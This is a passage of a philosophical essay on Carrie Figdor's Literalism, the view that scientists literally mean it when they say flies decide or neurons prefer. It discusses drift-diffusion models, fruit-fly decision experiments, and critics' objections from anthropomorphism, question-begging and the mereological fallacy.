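# Carrie Figdor on anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism in attributing minds

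## The charge of anthropomorphism and the human standard it assumes

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human mental characteristics to something that is not human. The word usually refers to a mistake, such as attributing stubbornness to a car. Yet biologists and neuroscientists routinely write that flies decide, neurons prefer and bacteria communicate, and they do so in research papers, where readers expect statements of fact. Philosophers call such words psychological predicates, meaning words or phrases that ascribe a mental capacity or activity. They disagree about whether "decides" refers to the same thing in a fly as in a person, and the force of the charge of anthropomorphism depends on the answer.

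Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, used light to add small pulses of voltage to certain neurons while fruit flies were telling odours apart. The flies decided sooner but slightly less accurately. On the researchers' account, the voltage in those cells is a running total of the evidence, and the decision is complete when the total reaches a threshold. *Stronger premicrosaccadic sensitivity enhancement for dark contrasts in the primate superior colliculus* describes 193 neurons in a midbrain region that helps to direct the gaze. Judging by which stimuli produced a higher firing rate, the researchers classed 126 neurons as preferring bright stimuli and 67 as preferring dark ones. Cámara, Salmond and Williams (2026), in *Microbial quorum sensing signals, symbiosis, secrets and sabotage*, review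 the small molecules that bacteria release and detect, through which a whole population coordinates its behaviour. They call this process cell–cell communication.

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, works on the foundations of psychology and on how to compare cognitive abilities across species. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argues that we should take statements attributing psychological capacities to nonhumans literally, and that we should not use human cognition as the standard for measuring everything else.

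In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova expects most people to resist taking such words literally, citing papers on neurons that represent confidence in a decision and on awareness in the root cap of a plant. Figdor does limit the claim's scope. A commenter on *1. The Problem*, the first of four 2018 blog posts setting out the book's argument, brought up Richard Dawkins's selfish genes as a case of the same kind. Figdor replied that Dawkins was writing popular science. Figdor granted that scientists do use metaphors, but said the book's question is how to read the peer-reviewed literature.

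### Two complaints under one name

The objection that it is anthropomorphic to say a fly decides can mean two things. One is that "decide" names something people do, so the word cannot properly apply to a fly, whatever the fly turns out to be doing. The other is that people see minds too readily, and that the researcher has done so here. Better experiments on flies could partly settle the second objection, but not the first.

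Writers use "anthropomorphism" in several senses and do not always keep them apart. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy*, a philosophical paper on ascribing and withholding human qualities, records uses that include unjustified attribution and a cognitive bias toward projecting human qualities onto animals. Dacey (2017), in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, finds writers shifting among three senses: overestimating an animal's intelligence, believing that an animal has some characteristically human trait (which might be true), and thinking about animals by analogy with ourselves. Dacey prefers to define anthropomorphism as a way of thinking, partly because the other definitions treat certain traits as characteristically human, and it is unclear why humans should have a special claim to them.

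Psychologists have worried about anthropomorphic bias for more than a century. Their best-known remedy is Morgan's Canon, which the comparative psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. As Białek gives it, the rule forbids attributing a "higher psychological faculty" to an animal if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" is enough to explain its behaviour. In the modern version, researchers should adopt the simplest psychological process that predicts the behaviour. Białek adds that Morgan took evolution for a linear process ending in humans, so the Canon's scale already placed humans at the top.

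Dacey accepts that the bias is real. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short cartoon of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers attributed intentional actions to the shapes. Eyes, hands, faces and movement at roughly human speed all prompt people to ascribe conscious states. Expertise probably doesn't protect against it, since unconscious biases turn up in the considered judgements of doctors and judges and in scientists' hiring decisions.

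Dacey rejects Morgan's Canon because it corrects only for overrating animals' intelligence, and anthropomorphic bias produces other errors too. For example, a 1961 photograph shows the chimpanzee Ham on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space, with what looks like a grin of excitement or pride. In chimpanzees, that expression is a fear grin. Someone who sees happiness in it misreads Ham but doesn't overrate his intelligence, since fear takes about as much intelligence as happiness, so the Canon doesn't correct the mistake.

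Dacey also doubts that the Canon works where it should work best. In experiments on racial bias, participants had to say whether an image showed a tool or a weapon after glimpsing a black or a white face. Participants told to avoid using race made more biased errors than those given no such instruction. In a later study, participants who resolved to think the word "safe" on seeing a black face showed less bias, while resolving to think "accurate" or "quick" made no difference. Dacey likens the Canon to the instructions that failed, and suggests that researchers work through checklists of rival hypotheses. This evidence is indirect, since no participants were judging animals, and Dacey grants that the suggestions still need testing.

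Figdor's argument answers the complaint about the word but not the complaint about bias, since a statement meant literally can still be false. In *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa*, biologists write that bacteria communicate and cooperate, but in the same passage they caution that a bacterium's response to a chemical from another bacterium is not necessarily communication. The chemical might be only a cue or a means of manipulation, depending on how the exchange affects each party's fitness. This caution makes sense only if "communicate" has conditions that a bacterium can meet or fail to meet. It does not show that these are the conditions people meet when they talk.

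The charge of bias also requires a fact that the biased person gets wrong, which in Ham's case is a fact about his state. Dacey is wary of naming that state, and explains in a note that "happiness" and "fear" stand for whatever the chimpanzee analogue may be, not for the human states. A reader who followed Figdor would see no need for this precaution, because a chimpanzee's fear could simply be fear in the form that chimpanzees have it.

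### Anthropomorphic by definition

In the 2018 posts, Figdor speaks mainly of anthropocentrism, which here means taking the human case as the standard for what counts as a real instance of a mental capacity. The explicit link to anthropomorphism comes later. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2023), which appeared in February 2024, compares three conceptual schemes for thinking about cognition. The oldest defines cognition by the abilities that make up human thinking. In this scheme, language is the system humans have for communicating thought, and episodic memory is what humans exhibit when they think about their own past experiences. A communication system that lacks the hierarchical syntax of human language is therefore not a language, and an animal whose abilities fall short of ours in some such way has at best a "proto-" version of the capacity.

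If remembering by definition has the human features, then anyone who says that a jay remembers is crediting the jay with something human. The claim is anthropomorphic before anyone has studied jays. Within this scheme, as Figdor puts it, ascriptions of cognitive abilities to nonhumans "must be anthropomorphic".

Given the definition, the charge is correct, but it cannot support the definition because it presupposes it. A critic who argues that "decide" should be reserved for humans because "flies decide" is anthropomorphic has already assumed that the verb applies only to humans. Figdor made a similar reply in 2018 to the commenter who took the new uses for metaphors, saying that this claim begs the question by assuming the verb has a meaning that could not be literally true of a nonhuman.

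This removes one argument for the human standard, but others remain. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, for instance, follow Wittgenstein in tying the meaning of mental words to the behaviour of living human beings and whatever resembles them, and their view needs a separate answer.

Figdor argues that the human scheme remains the implicit default in most of psychology and in moral and political philosophy, though she concedes that it can look like a straw man. In 1993 the psychologist Sara Shettleworth called for an end to the anthropocentric perspective in comparative psychology, partly because comparisons between species still used human cognition as the standard. Ordinary speakers have never applied the scheme strictly, and Figdor remarks that Descartes did not convince them that animals feel no pain.

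People no longer treat human perception as the standard for all perception. They know what seeing is from their own case, but nobody infers that only humans see. The mantis shrimp, a marine crustacean, has vision even though its visual system is very different from ours. An animal can go blind by losing the kind of sight its own species has. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, the last of the 2018 posts, Figdor objects to views that treat nonhuman capacities as deflated versions of human ones. Such views are like calling mantis shrimp vision inferior to ours when it has only been shown to be different.

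Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, adds a comparison from anatomy. No biologist treats the cat's skull as the standard and the skulls of other species as less than full-fledged. Likewise, pigeons can judge the distance of things in the sky without a reference point on land, and humans cannot, but nobody concludes from this that human vision is not full-fledged.

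The analogy shows that a concept people acquired from their own case can stop depending on that case, but not that "decide" or "remember" will do the same. To connect perception with cognition, Figdor says in the posts that the line between them is fading, but does not defend this. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a stronger perceptual case, in which the nonhuman example came first. When Donald Griffin discovered echolocation in bats, it seemed to be a capacity that humans lacked, and there is now some reason to think that humans have it too, in their own way. But echolocation is also a form of perception, so a sceptic about deciding will still want an example from cognition.

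### Literalism and the properties we possess

Figdor calls her positive view Literalism. Her book defines it as the view that, in contexts that people standardly interpret as fact-stating, uses of psychological predicates for the wider range of entities "are best interpreted as literal with sameness of reference". The reference of a word is what it picks out in the world. So if Literalism is right, "decides" is literal in "the fly decides" and picks out the same capacity as it does in "the juror decides".

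Sameness of reference is more contentious than literal use. One could grant that fly researchers use "decide" literally but hold that it has become a technical term for something else. Figdor would call such uses literal but not Literal, reserving the capital for literal uses that also keep the same reference. Some biologists do seem to have a single capacity in mind across species. *Developmental and genetic modulation of evidence integration dynamics in zebrafish sensorimotor decision-making* groups rats, mice, flies and primates as animals that gather evidence over time, and describes them as sharing strategies for processing information. But "decide" might refer to more than a shared strategy when applied to people. Figdor bases the case for sameness on mathematical models that fit both humans and nonhumans, such as the drift-diffusion model of two-way choice.

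Under the definition, claims that flies decide things are truth-apt, meaning they can be true or false, but all of them could be false. The definition also leaves open what deciding is. A behaviourist, who takes mental words to refer to patterns of behaviour, can be a Literalist as long as the behaviourism covers people as well. Figdor does not expect every mental word to survive, just as orichalcum, a metal of ancient legend, has no place in the periodic table.

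Figdor's thesis is more neutral in this respect than her argument for it. In *Why I am not a Literalist*, Drayson (2020) takes Figdor's main support to be the scientific claim that nonhumans have turned out to possess the same psychological properties as humans. On that reading, it would be hard to accept the argument and stay undecided about the flies.

In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor distinguishes four possible meanings of "the psychological properties we possess" to show what Literalism excludes.

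A person might mean that these properties are exclusively human. A Literalist can agree if this means only that human vision is unique to humans in the way the human hand is. In the same sense, the mantis shrimp's visual system is unique to mantis shrimps.

Another possible meaning is that human psychological properties are the only ones there are. This too is compatible with Literalism. If the science behind the new uses is bad and only humans have minds, then "flies decide" is false, but it is still a literal statement about deciding.

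Or the phrase might refer to the properties we think we have, based on how our mental lives appear to us from the inside. Literalists accept that we have this perspective and deny only that it must be correct. Figdor compares concepts of mental states to the concept of water. Around 600 BC nobody supposed that water had a hidden essence, and Thales thought it was the hidden essence of everything else. Chemists later discovered what water was, and the concept changed accordingly. Concepts of mental states could change in the same way.

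The conflict arises with a fourth meaning, that our psychological properties really are what we take them to be. On this view, we already know what deciding is, entirely from observing ourselves. The word "deciding" can then apply only to things with the features we find in humans, and no discovery about flies could be relevant to what deciding is. Figdor thinks this should be unacceptable to anyone who, unlike Descartes, believes that science can study the mind.

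Few philosophers today would explicitly defend the fourth meaning. A more likely opponent accepts that science can correct our picture of deciding, but thinks the relevant science is the study of humans, because a decision is whatever process goes on in humans when they decide. Figdor's wording is broad enough to cover this view, since it includes features of human embodiment that we are "just learning about in our own case". But the appeal to science has less force against this opponent, who already accepts it. Figdor needs a reason why evidence from flies should help settle what the word "decision" refers to.

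The fourth meaning conflates how people learn about minds with what makes something a mind. Figdor does not object to learning about minds by studying humans, as most psychologists do. In the 2022 paper, human abilities remain an important source of evidence about cognition, though they cannot define it. Similarly, a student can learn what a skull is from a cat's skull without treating cats as the standard for all skulls.

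Figdor also points out that "our own case" can be read narrowly or broadly. Strictly, each person observes only their own mind, but defenders of the human standard extend the case to all humans without addressing the problem of other minds. Figdor considers it scientifically unjustified to then stop at the human species. The Notre Dame reviewer is less troubled by the human starting point, arguing that our concepts will always reflect our perspective, and that a kind of anthropocentrism which acknowledges this need not rank other minds below ours.

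## Figdor's argument from scientific models, and objections to it

An opponent may accept that science can correct our picture of deciding but think that only the study of humans can do so. Figdor replies that psychologists built a mathematical model of how people decide, and the same model turned out to fit flies. In *The Evidence*, the second of the 2018 blog posts, Figdor calls this kind of evidence quantitative analogy. Most of the evidence for the new uses of psychological words has so far been qualitative analogy, which relies on an observed likeness in structure or behaviour.

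Habituation in the mimosa plant is an example of qualitative analogy. The plant folds its leaves when disturbed, but if harmless drops of water hit it repeatedly, it folds them less and eventually stops. The researchers who observed this called it habituation, a type of learning that psychologists have studied closely in animals. According to Gamboa's *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (2023), some botanists reply that extending neurobiological concepts to plants in this way relies on "superficial analogies". Such disputes are hard to settle because people disagree about how much likeness is enough and tend to measure it against the human case. Smortchkova notes that Figdor ranks qualitative analogy lower because it leaves the human-centred standard for psychological words in place.

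A mathematical model provides a different kind of test, because whether it fits data from a new species doesn't depend on how human the species looks. Scientists choose which model to try, but they can't control whether it fits unless they manipulate the data. Figdor therefore regards a good fit as strong but not conclusive evidence that the species has the capacity being modelled.

### What carries over when a model does

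Figdor explains the idea with the Lotka-Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall. In its standard form it has two linked equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey breed at rate α, and predators eat them at a rate proportional to xy, which reflects how often the two meet. Predators multiply when they eat and die at rate γ. When cod are plentiful, sharks multiply and eat most of them. Many sharks then starve, and the cod recover.

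Following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, Figdor distinguishes the model's structure, the pair of equations, from its construal, the modeller's statement of what the symbols stand for. The symbols originally stood for fish in the Adriatic. To extend the model, scientists apply the same structure to something else and see whether the new data fit.

Ecologists have extended this model to foxes and rabbits, where the idea of predation carries over along with the equations. Figdor also lists an extension to wages and jobs, where the equations carry over but most of the construal does not, since nobody infers that wages prey on jobs. Figdor's argument depends on the extension from people to flies being like the one from sharks to foxes, and the equations alone cannot guarantee that.

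### Deciding as the accumulation of evidence

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the drift-diffusion model from data on people, often undergraduates, making simple two-way choices. A participant might see a stimulus and press one key if it matches a sample and another if it doesn't. The model divides the response time into non-decision time, which covers taking in the stimulus and preparing to press the key, and decision time, during which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold.

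In the simplest version, the evidence x starts at zero, midway between the two answers, and changes according to

dx = v dt + dW

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. It is high when the stimulus is clear and low when the stimulus is hard to read. The term dW is random noise, which pushes the total up or down from moment to moment. A correct response occurs when x reaches +a, and an error occurs when noise carries it to −a instead. If the noise has unit size, then

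probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The values below are invented to illustrate the formulas, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Choice | Drift v | Threshold a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hard, with a higher threshold | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

With the threshold held constant, the hard choice takes about twice as long as the easy one and still produces many more errors. Doubling the threshold recovers much of the lost accuracy, because a brief run of misleading evidence is less likely to carry the total to the wrong side, but it makes the decision take more than three times as long. This trade-off between speed and accuracy follows from the same equation as the effect of difficulty.

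### The flies and the neurons

DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck tested the model on fruit flies in 2014. According to the University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014), they trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour. Each fly then chose between the two ends of a narrow chamber, with that concentration coming from one end and a different concentration from the other. When the concentrations were very different, the flies chose quickly and almost always went to the correct end. When the concentrations were close, the flies took much longer and made more mistakes. Models developed for humans and other primates matched this behaviour.

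Wong and colleagues, whose light experiment came from the same line of research, describe a later version of the odour experiment. Each fly received twelve 15-second exposures to the odour at 10 parts per million, paired with electric shocks. It then had two minutes in a five-centimetre chamber, with 10 parts per million in one arm and 1, 4, 5, 7 or 9 in the other. In the model, the drift rate is high for a contrast of 10 against 1 and low for 10 against 9.

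The 2014 experiment also compared normal flies with flies carrying mutations in a gene called FoxP. The mutants took longer to make difficult choices. If they had only been more cautious, with a higher threshold for deciding, they should also have been more accurate, but they were not. DasGupta compared the evidence to water collecting in a bucket, and suggested that in the mutants either the inflow had slowed to a trickle or the bucket was leaking.

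Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, traced the delay to about 160 of the fly's 100,000 neurons. Signals from the odour gradually raise the voltage in each of these cells until it fires. Without FoxP, one potassium current across the cell membrane was nearly twice as dense, so the cells needed a stronger input to fire and took longer to do so.

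Figdor mentions that the FoxP family of genes is also linked to cognitive deficits in humans, but this adds little to the case. Related genes can have different functions in different animals, and Miesenböck warned in 2014 that calling FoxP a "decision-making gene" would very likely be wrong.

The book's other main example concerns neurons. The temporal-difference model describes how an animal learns to expect a reward after a signal. At each moment, the model compares the current prediction of reward with the previous one and with any reward that has arrived, and uses the error to adjust later predictions. As Gamboa recounts, Suri and Schultz trained an artificial neural network this way in 2001 and compared it with recordings from monkeys' brains. The network's error signal resembled the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond first to an unexpected reward and later to the signal that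 precedes it, and fire less when an expected reward doesn't come. Figdor concluded that populations of neurons learn to predict rewards in a sense quantitatively similar to the sense in which people and rats do.

### The Modified Argument

Philosophers have long argued that other people have minds because they behave as I do, and my own behaviour has mental causes. Figdor adapts this reasoning into what the blog post calls the Modified Argument:

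1. My decision-making processes cause my choosing behaviour.
2. Scientists have a quantitative model of decision-making that fits my choosing behaviour and that of others.
3. Either the model has the same construal for the others as it has for me, or I am unique and it needs a different construal for them.
4. The hypothesis of a single construal is better, because it explains all the cases.
5. So the others probably have decision-making processes too.

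In the modified argument, the "others" include fruit flies. Figdor claims that anyone who accepts the original argument needs a good reason to reject the modified one, and that "flies aren't human" is not a good reason. Because this claim is conditional, it is not meant to refute someone who doubts that other people have minds.

A commenter on the post denied that decisions cause behaviour, since a person can decide to do something and then not do it. Figdor replied that the model doesn't require every decision to lead straight to action. It describes how a decision comes about and leaves room for other causes between the decision and the movement. Figdor added that if something counted as a decision only when one could also decide whether to act on it, it would be hard to see where the deciding would stop.

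The choice between a shared construal and my being unique is more vulnerable to objection. Rejecting a shared construal is far-fetched for other people, because I would have to be the only thinking person among many similar bodies. It is much less far-fetched for flies, because someone could give the model one construal for humans, or for all mammals, and another for insects, without treating anyone as unique. There is reason to take a single explanation for both groups seriously, but the argument needs evidence that their processes are alike.

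### Traffic is not a liquid

Drayson supports this point with an example from physics. Equations that describe how liquids flow also predict the movement of cars, because flow rate varies with density in traffic much as it does in a liquid. We learn something about traffic from the fit, but we don't conclude that traffic is liquid. Physicists didn't learn from the equations that liquids are fluid either, since they assumed this when they built the models. Ratcliff likewise assumed that people make decisions. Drayson asks why the model's success with flies should show that flies decide, if its success with people isn't how we know that people do.

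In the book, Figdor appeals partly to the modellers' intentions, since the modellers mean the same thing by the symbols in both cases. Drayson replies that intending a symbol to represent something doesn't ensure that the thing is there. Figdor also concedes that if the model fitted a body of water, we would have legitimate scientific reasons to deny that the water was deciding. This makes a model's fit defeasible evidence. Figdor (2020) accepts this in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, a reply to Drayson and two other critics, saying that fitting the model "does not prove fruit flies make decisions" but is excellent confirmatory evidence.

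Gamboa doubts that it is even strong evidence. Some models predict behaviour without describing what produces it. In a 1960 task by the psychologist Hoffman, people judged the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine cues, such as their high-school rating and their mother's education. Equations that weight the cues and add them up predict such judgements accurately. Psychologists say that people behave as if they solved these equations, but few conclude that people actually solve them in their heads.

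The drift-diffusion model supports the argument better, because it predicts the spread of response times as well as the choices. But Gamboa points to Bayesian models that can make exactly the same predictions. In these models, the subject generates predictions about the possible stimuli, compares them with noisy input and calculates how likely each stimulus is. Researchers can convert the settings of one model into settings of the other, so they cannot tell from a good fit which process is taking place, even in people.

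This damages Figdor's claim about sameness more than the claim that flies decide. Both models describe a subject that gathers evidence until it has enough to choose, so either could reasonably count as a model of deciding. But a fly might use one process and a person the other, and their choices and response times could still fit the same equations. Whether that would be one capacity or two depends on how finely we divide up capacities, which the model doesn't determine.

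However, the case for the flies no longer rests only on how well the model fits the data. When Wong and colleagues used light to raise the voltage in the cells that Groschner and colleagues had identified, the flies' choices changed as they should if that voltage is a running total of evidence. These experiments support the claim that a process inside the fly accumulates evidence, though they don't show that people accumulate it in the same way. Drayson and Gamboa are right that a shared equation is weak evidence for a shared process, but the comparison with traffic understates what biologists now know about flies, because nobody has found comparable evidence that traffic is a liquid.

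### The models that do not fit

Drayson also argues that the drift-diffusion model is only one of several models of decision-making, and that others count against the claim that flies make decisions. Some psychologists describe deciding as a sequence in which a person formulates a problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory, picks a rule and uses it to evaluate the options. Some neuroscientists model decisions through activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a brain region that flies lack. Neither kind of model has succeeded with flies.

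In her book, Figdor dismisses such evidence on the ground that it holds flies to the standard of an absurdly rational and complicated human. But the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, as Drayson observes, and its drift rate is an abstraction from the evidence-gathering that the richer models describe. If starting from people makes a model anthropocentric, this one is too. Figdor might say that equations avoid the bias because they don't refer to anything specifically human. Drayson replies that they don't refer to anything physical or causal either, so they are equally compatible with an immaterial mind, which is awkward for a naturalist like Figdor.

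Drayson has shown that Figdor cannot dismiss the richer models just by calling them anthropocentric. But the counterevidence is weaker than it looks. We shouldn't expect a model of one region of primate cortex to fit an insect, and the fly has its own cells that appear to accumulate evidence. An undergraduate who takes half a second to judge whether two shapes match probably doesn't retrieve options or choose a rule. If those steps are essential to deciding, many of the human choices that Ratcliff modelled were not decisions. It seems more likely that "decision" covers both quick perceptual judgements and slow deliberation, and that flies make only the quick kind, if any.

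### From the flies to the word

Even if flies do have the same capacity, Drayson questions what follows about language. Figdor usually treats the models as evidence that flies decide, but in places she suggests that they fix what "decides" refers to, so that the word applies to whatever the drift-diffusion model fits. That would be a stipulation, like defining "liquid" as anything that obeys the equations of fluid flow. Drayson doubts that one model can be used in both ways. If fitting the model were enough to count as deciding, a body of water that fitted it would decide too, and there could be no scientific reasons to deny this. Figdor therefore has to treat the models only as evidence.

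Drayson also disputes Figdor's claim that psychological concepts are undergoing radical change. If flies turn out to make decisions, we may have learned only that more creatures make decisions than we thought. The concept would stay the same, just as the concept of gold does when someone finds a new deposit. It would have changed only if it had previously been restricted to humans, and Drayson finds little sign of that restriction in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, are well known for allowing that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could have them.

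This objection seems correct, but it does not count against Literalism itself, the thesis that the words are literal and have the same reference across species. As Drayson says, a Literalist can drop the claim about conceptual change and still accept that "decides" applies to more things than people supposed.

### Does the argument assume that flies decide?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, raises a different worry, that an argument starting from the results of the 2014 study seems to assume what is in dispute. By Figdor's own account, the study aimed to find out whether a mutation affected how flies make decisions, not to show that they make them. The researchers therefore took it for granted that flies were decision-makers and used the model to study the details.

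García Rodríguez illustrates the problem by imagining a world in which people live among automata that look and behave exactly as they do. All the people except one man die, and he doesn't notice. He reasons that the figures around him must have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of why they behave like him, but he is wrong. Appealing to simplicity could help him work out what another person is thinking once he knows that the person thinks, but it cannot rule out that he is surrounded by automata. García Rodríguez argues that, in the same way, we might use a model to find out which decision processes a fly uses if we already grant that it decides.

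Figdor (2020) replied to the objection in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain*. According to García Rodríguez, she replied that the comparison with other minds only supports her main argument, which is from scientific practice. Scientists extend models to new subjects to explain data, and to do so they assume that the subjects are doing something cognitive. Nobody can fault them for not proving this first, because extending a model works that way.

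García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, answers that the complaint is about Figdor's argument, not the scientists, because Figdor, unlike them, is asking how far psychological words properly extend. Concluding only that scientists treat flies as deciders would repeat the premise, and the scientists' assumption is not enough to establish that the words really do extend to flies.

The rejoinder succeeds against the ambitious conclusion, but the automata example sets too high a standard. Any inference to the best explanation can be wrong in some possible world, and Figdor claims only that flies probably decide. The model could also have failed to fit. If the flies had taken equally long over every pair of odours, it would not have fitted, whatever the researchers had assumed. But the experiment did not test whether "deciding" is the right description of a process that fits the model.

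The more modest conclusion is better supported than García Rodríguez allows. Literalism is partly a thesis about what scientists mean, and their assumptions are good evidence of that. Researchers who assume that flies make decisions, and design experiments accordingly, presumably mean it literally when they write that flies decide. Their practice supports this literal reading much more than it supports the further claim that "decide" refers to the same capacity in flies and in people.

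### The human side of the comparison

The objections so far concern the step from people to flies. Smortchkova instead questions the starting point, arguing that psychologists had already replaced the ordinary idea of a decision with a much more abstract one by the time they had a model to extend. A defender of the ordinary idea could say that "decision" was not literal even when psychologists applied it to undergraduates. Extending the model to flies would then take the word from one non-literal use to another.

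Abstraction alone doesn't make a word non-literal. An equation for a falling apple leaves out its colour and taste but is still about the apple. People who press a key to say that two shapes match are deciding by ordinary standards, and the drift-diffusion model describes part of what they do. But the objection limits what the model can establish. A juror who spends a week weighing testimony may remember earlier cases, argue with others and worry about being wrong, and the model was not built to describe any of that.

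Smortchkova also asks what happens where no model is available. Figdor's cases from plants and bacteria rest on qualitative analogy, which she considers weaker. Psychologists still disagree about whether animals have episodic memory and whether infants who cannot yet speak understand other minds, and a quantitative argument about flies choosing between odours doesn't settle these disagreements. Smortchkova suspects that they are partly about method and not just resistance to change.

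Even a perfect match between the flies' choices and human perceptual choices would leave open what the ordinary verb "decides" means. It may refer to the accumulation of evidence wherever that occurs, in which case the juror's week of worry is one elaborate human form of deciding. Or the worry and the argument may be part of what the word means, in which case the flies share only a component of deciding. No experiment on flies can show which reading is correct without some account of what gives the word its meaning.

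## What the human case settles about the meaning of mental words

Figdor defends Literalism partly by ruling out its rivals. García Rodríguez arranges the rival views as answers to three questions about a sentence such as "the neuron prefers bright stimuli". Is it meaningful? If so, is it literal? If it is literal, does "prefers" refer to the same thing as it does in a sentence about a person? A Literalist answers yes to all three. On the Nonsense view, the sentence has no meaning. On the Metaphor view, it is meaningful but figurative. On the Technical view, it is literal, but "prefers" refers to something other than human preference.

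Figdor treats Literalism as the default because it matches what scientists appear to say. She therefore thinks it is enough to show that no one has made a convincing case for a rival view. This argument works only if she has considered all the rivals.

### Nonsense

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker defended the Nonsense view in their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. They hold that "the brain thinks" is senseless rather than false, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

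Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, start from the grounds on which people apply mental words. If a little girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, her behaviour entitles us to say she thinks the cat is there. A piece of her brain can't toddle over, look under the sofa or seem puzzled when there is no cat, so nothing it does could count as believing. Bennett and Hacker add that researchers must agree on what counts as showing consciousness before they investigate its causes, because otherwise they couldn't identify what they were investigating.

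Ascribing such attributes to the brain is an example of what they call the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part something that makes sense only of the whole, such as saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. They accept that parts and wholes can share some attributes, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

This objection applies to neurons but not to flies, plants or bacteria, which are whole organisms. Bennett and Hacker similarly think that saying a computer literally remembers is a mistake, but not a mereological one. To rule out mental words for whole organisms, they need their other principle, taken from Wittgenstein, that such words apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them. A fly that hesitates between two similar odours behaves at least a little like a person facing a hard choice. One could therefore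 accept their case against saying that neurons decide and still allow that flies do.

Figdor replies that the rules for using mental words have changed, and that evidence from mathematical models now helps determine where those words apply. Bennett and Hacker object only to the misuse of existing concepts in neuroscience, not to the introduction of new ones. They could accept that the rules have changed and conclude that "decide" has become a different word.

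In the comments on *2. The Evidence*, Figdor also says that Bennett and Hacker describe the kind of evidence that would show that brains make decisions, but wrongly assume that nobody will ever have it. A commenter disputed this, quoting Bennett and Hacker's statement that we don't even know what would show this. The commenter seems to be right about their position. Bennett and Hacker challenge the philosopher Daniel Dennett to name an experiment that would prove that a girl's prefrontal cortex "sort of believes" the cat is under the sofa, but they plainly think no such experiment is possible.

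Figdor has a better reply to the mereological fallacy. She suspects that it comes from applying principles about how objects are composed to activities. Perhaps nobody could build a dog out of tiny dogs, but a planet rotates and so do the nuclei of its atoms, an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor adds that a machine can lift boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. Even the principle about objects is doubtful. In the comments on the third post, Luke Roelofs pointed out that, on one theory, complex cells formed out of simpler ones, and Figdor was not sure that objects face any such constraint.

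These examples show that the same activity can sometimes be ascribed to both a whole and its parts, but Bennett and Hacker never denied this. The disagreement is about whether deciding is more like rotating or more like flying. Anything that turns about an axis rotates, whatever its size. Flying requires wings and engines to work together, so an engine can't do it alone. If accumulating evidence up to a threshold is enough for deciding, then the small group of cells that does this in a fly might decide just as the fly does. If deciding also requires acting on the result, only the fly decides.

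### The homuncular fallacy

If neurons make decisions, explaining human decisions by what neurons do can look circular. The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked this kind of explanation with a story about a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following a rulebook. Philosophers call the mistake the homuncular fallacy, from the Latin for "little man".

Homuncular functionalists, including Dennett and William Lycan, try to avoid it by explaining each mental capacity through different and simpler ones, and explaining those the same way. In their terms, the components must get ever "stupider", until their activities involve no intelligence at all.

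Figdor rejects this requirement. The lifting camshaft helps to explain how the machine lifts boxes, even though "lifts" appears in both descriptions. The planet is a weaker example, since the rotation of atomic nuclei does little to explain why a planet turns. Explanations of this kind leave open what lifting or rotating is, but mathematics can specify it. The equations of angular momentum, for example, apply to planets, ballerinas and nuclei alike. Figdor wants mathematical models to do the same for deciding, while neuroscientists find out how the entities at each level do it. Until they find out, the explanation is incomplete but not circular. She denies that neurons are little men, and proposes that "parts of men can, in principle, do what men do".

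Smortchkova agrees that breaking a capacity into parts need not mean finding simpler capacities, but doubts that every property works like rotation. We explain an object's colour by how it reflects light, not by the colours of its parts. Someone who wants a detailed understanding of belief or surprise might need that kind of explanation, so Smortchkova suggests deciding case by case. This seems right. The rotation example shows that a person and a neuron could share a mental capacity without making the explanation worthless, but Figdor still needs a separate argument for each capacity.

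### Metaphor

On the Metaphor view, which Figdor associates with Wilfrid Sellars and John Searle, "the neuron prefers bright stimuli" is meaningful in the way that "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is. The view starts from the fact that a word's meaning depends partly on its context. A word's uses can be more or less figurative, and readers understand the figurative ones through the literal ones. "Prefers" would then keep its standard meaning in talk about people and have an extended meaning in a paper about neurons.

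An anonymous referee argued to Figdor that when we report that an adult prefers something, many inferences follow, including what the person will choose and what would disappoint them. Reporting a neuron's preference, according to the referee, is "no more than a colorful redescription of the observed behavior". Figdor (2014) replies in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* that the referee is assuming the very interpretation of the neuron sentence that is in dispute.

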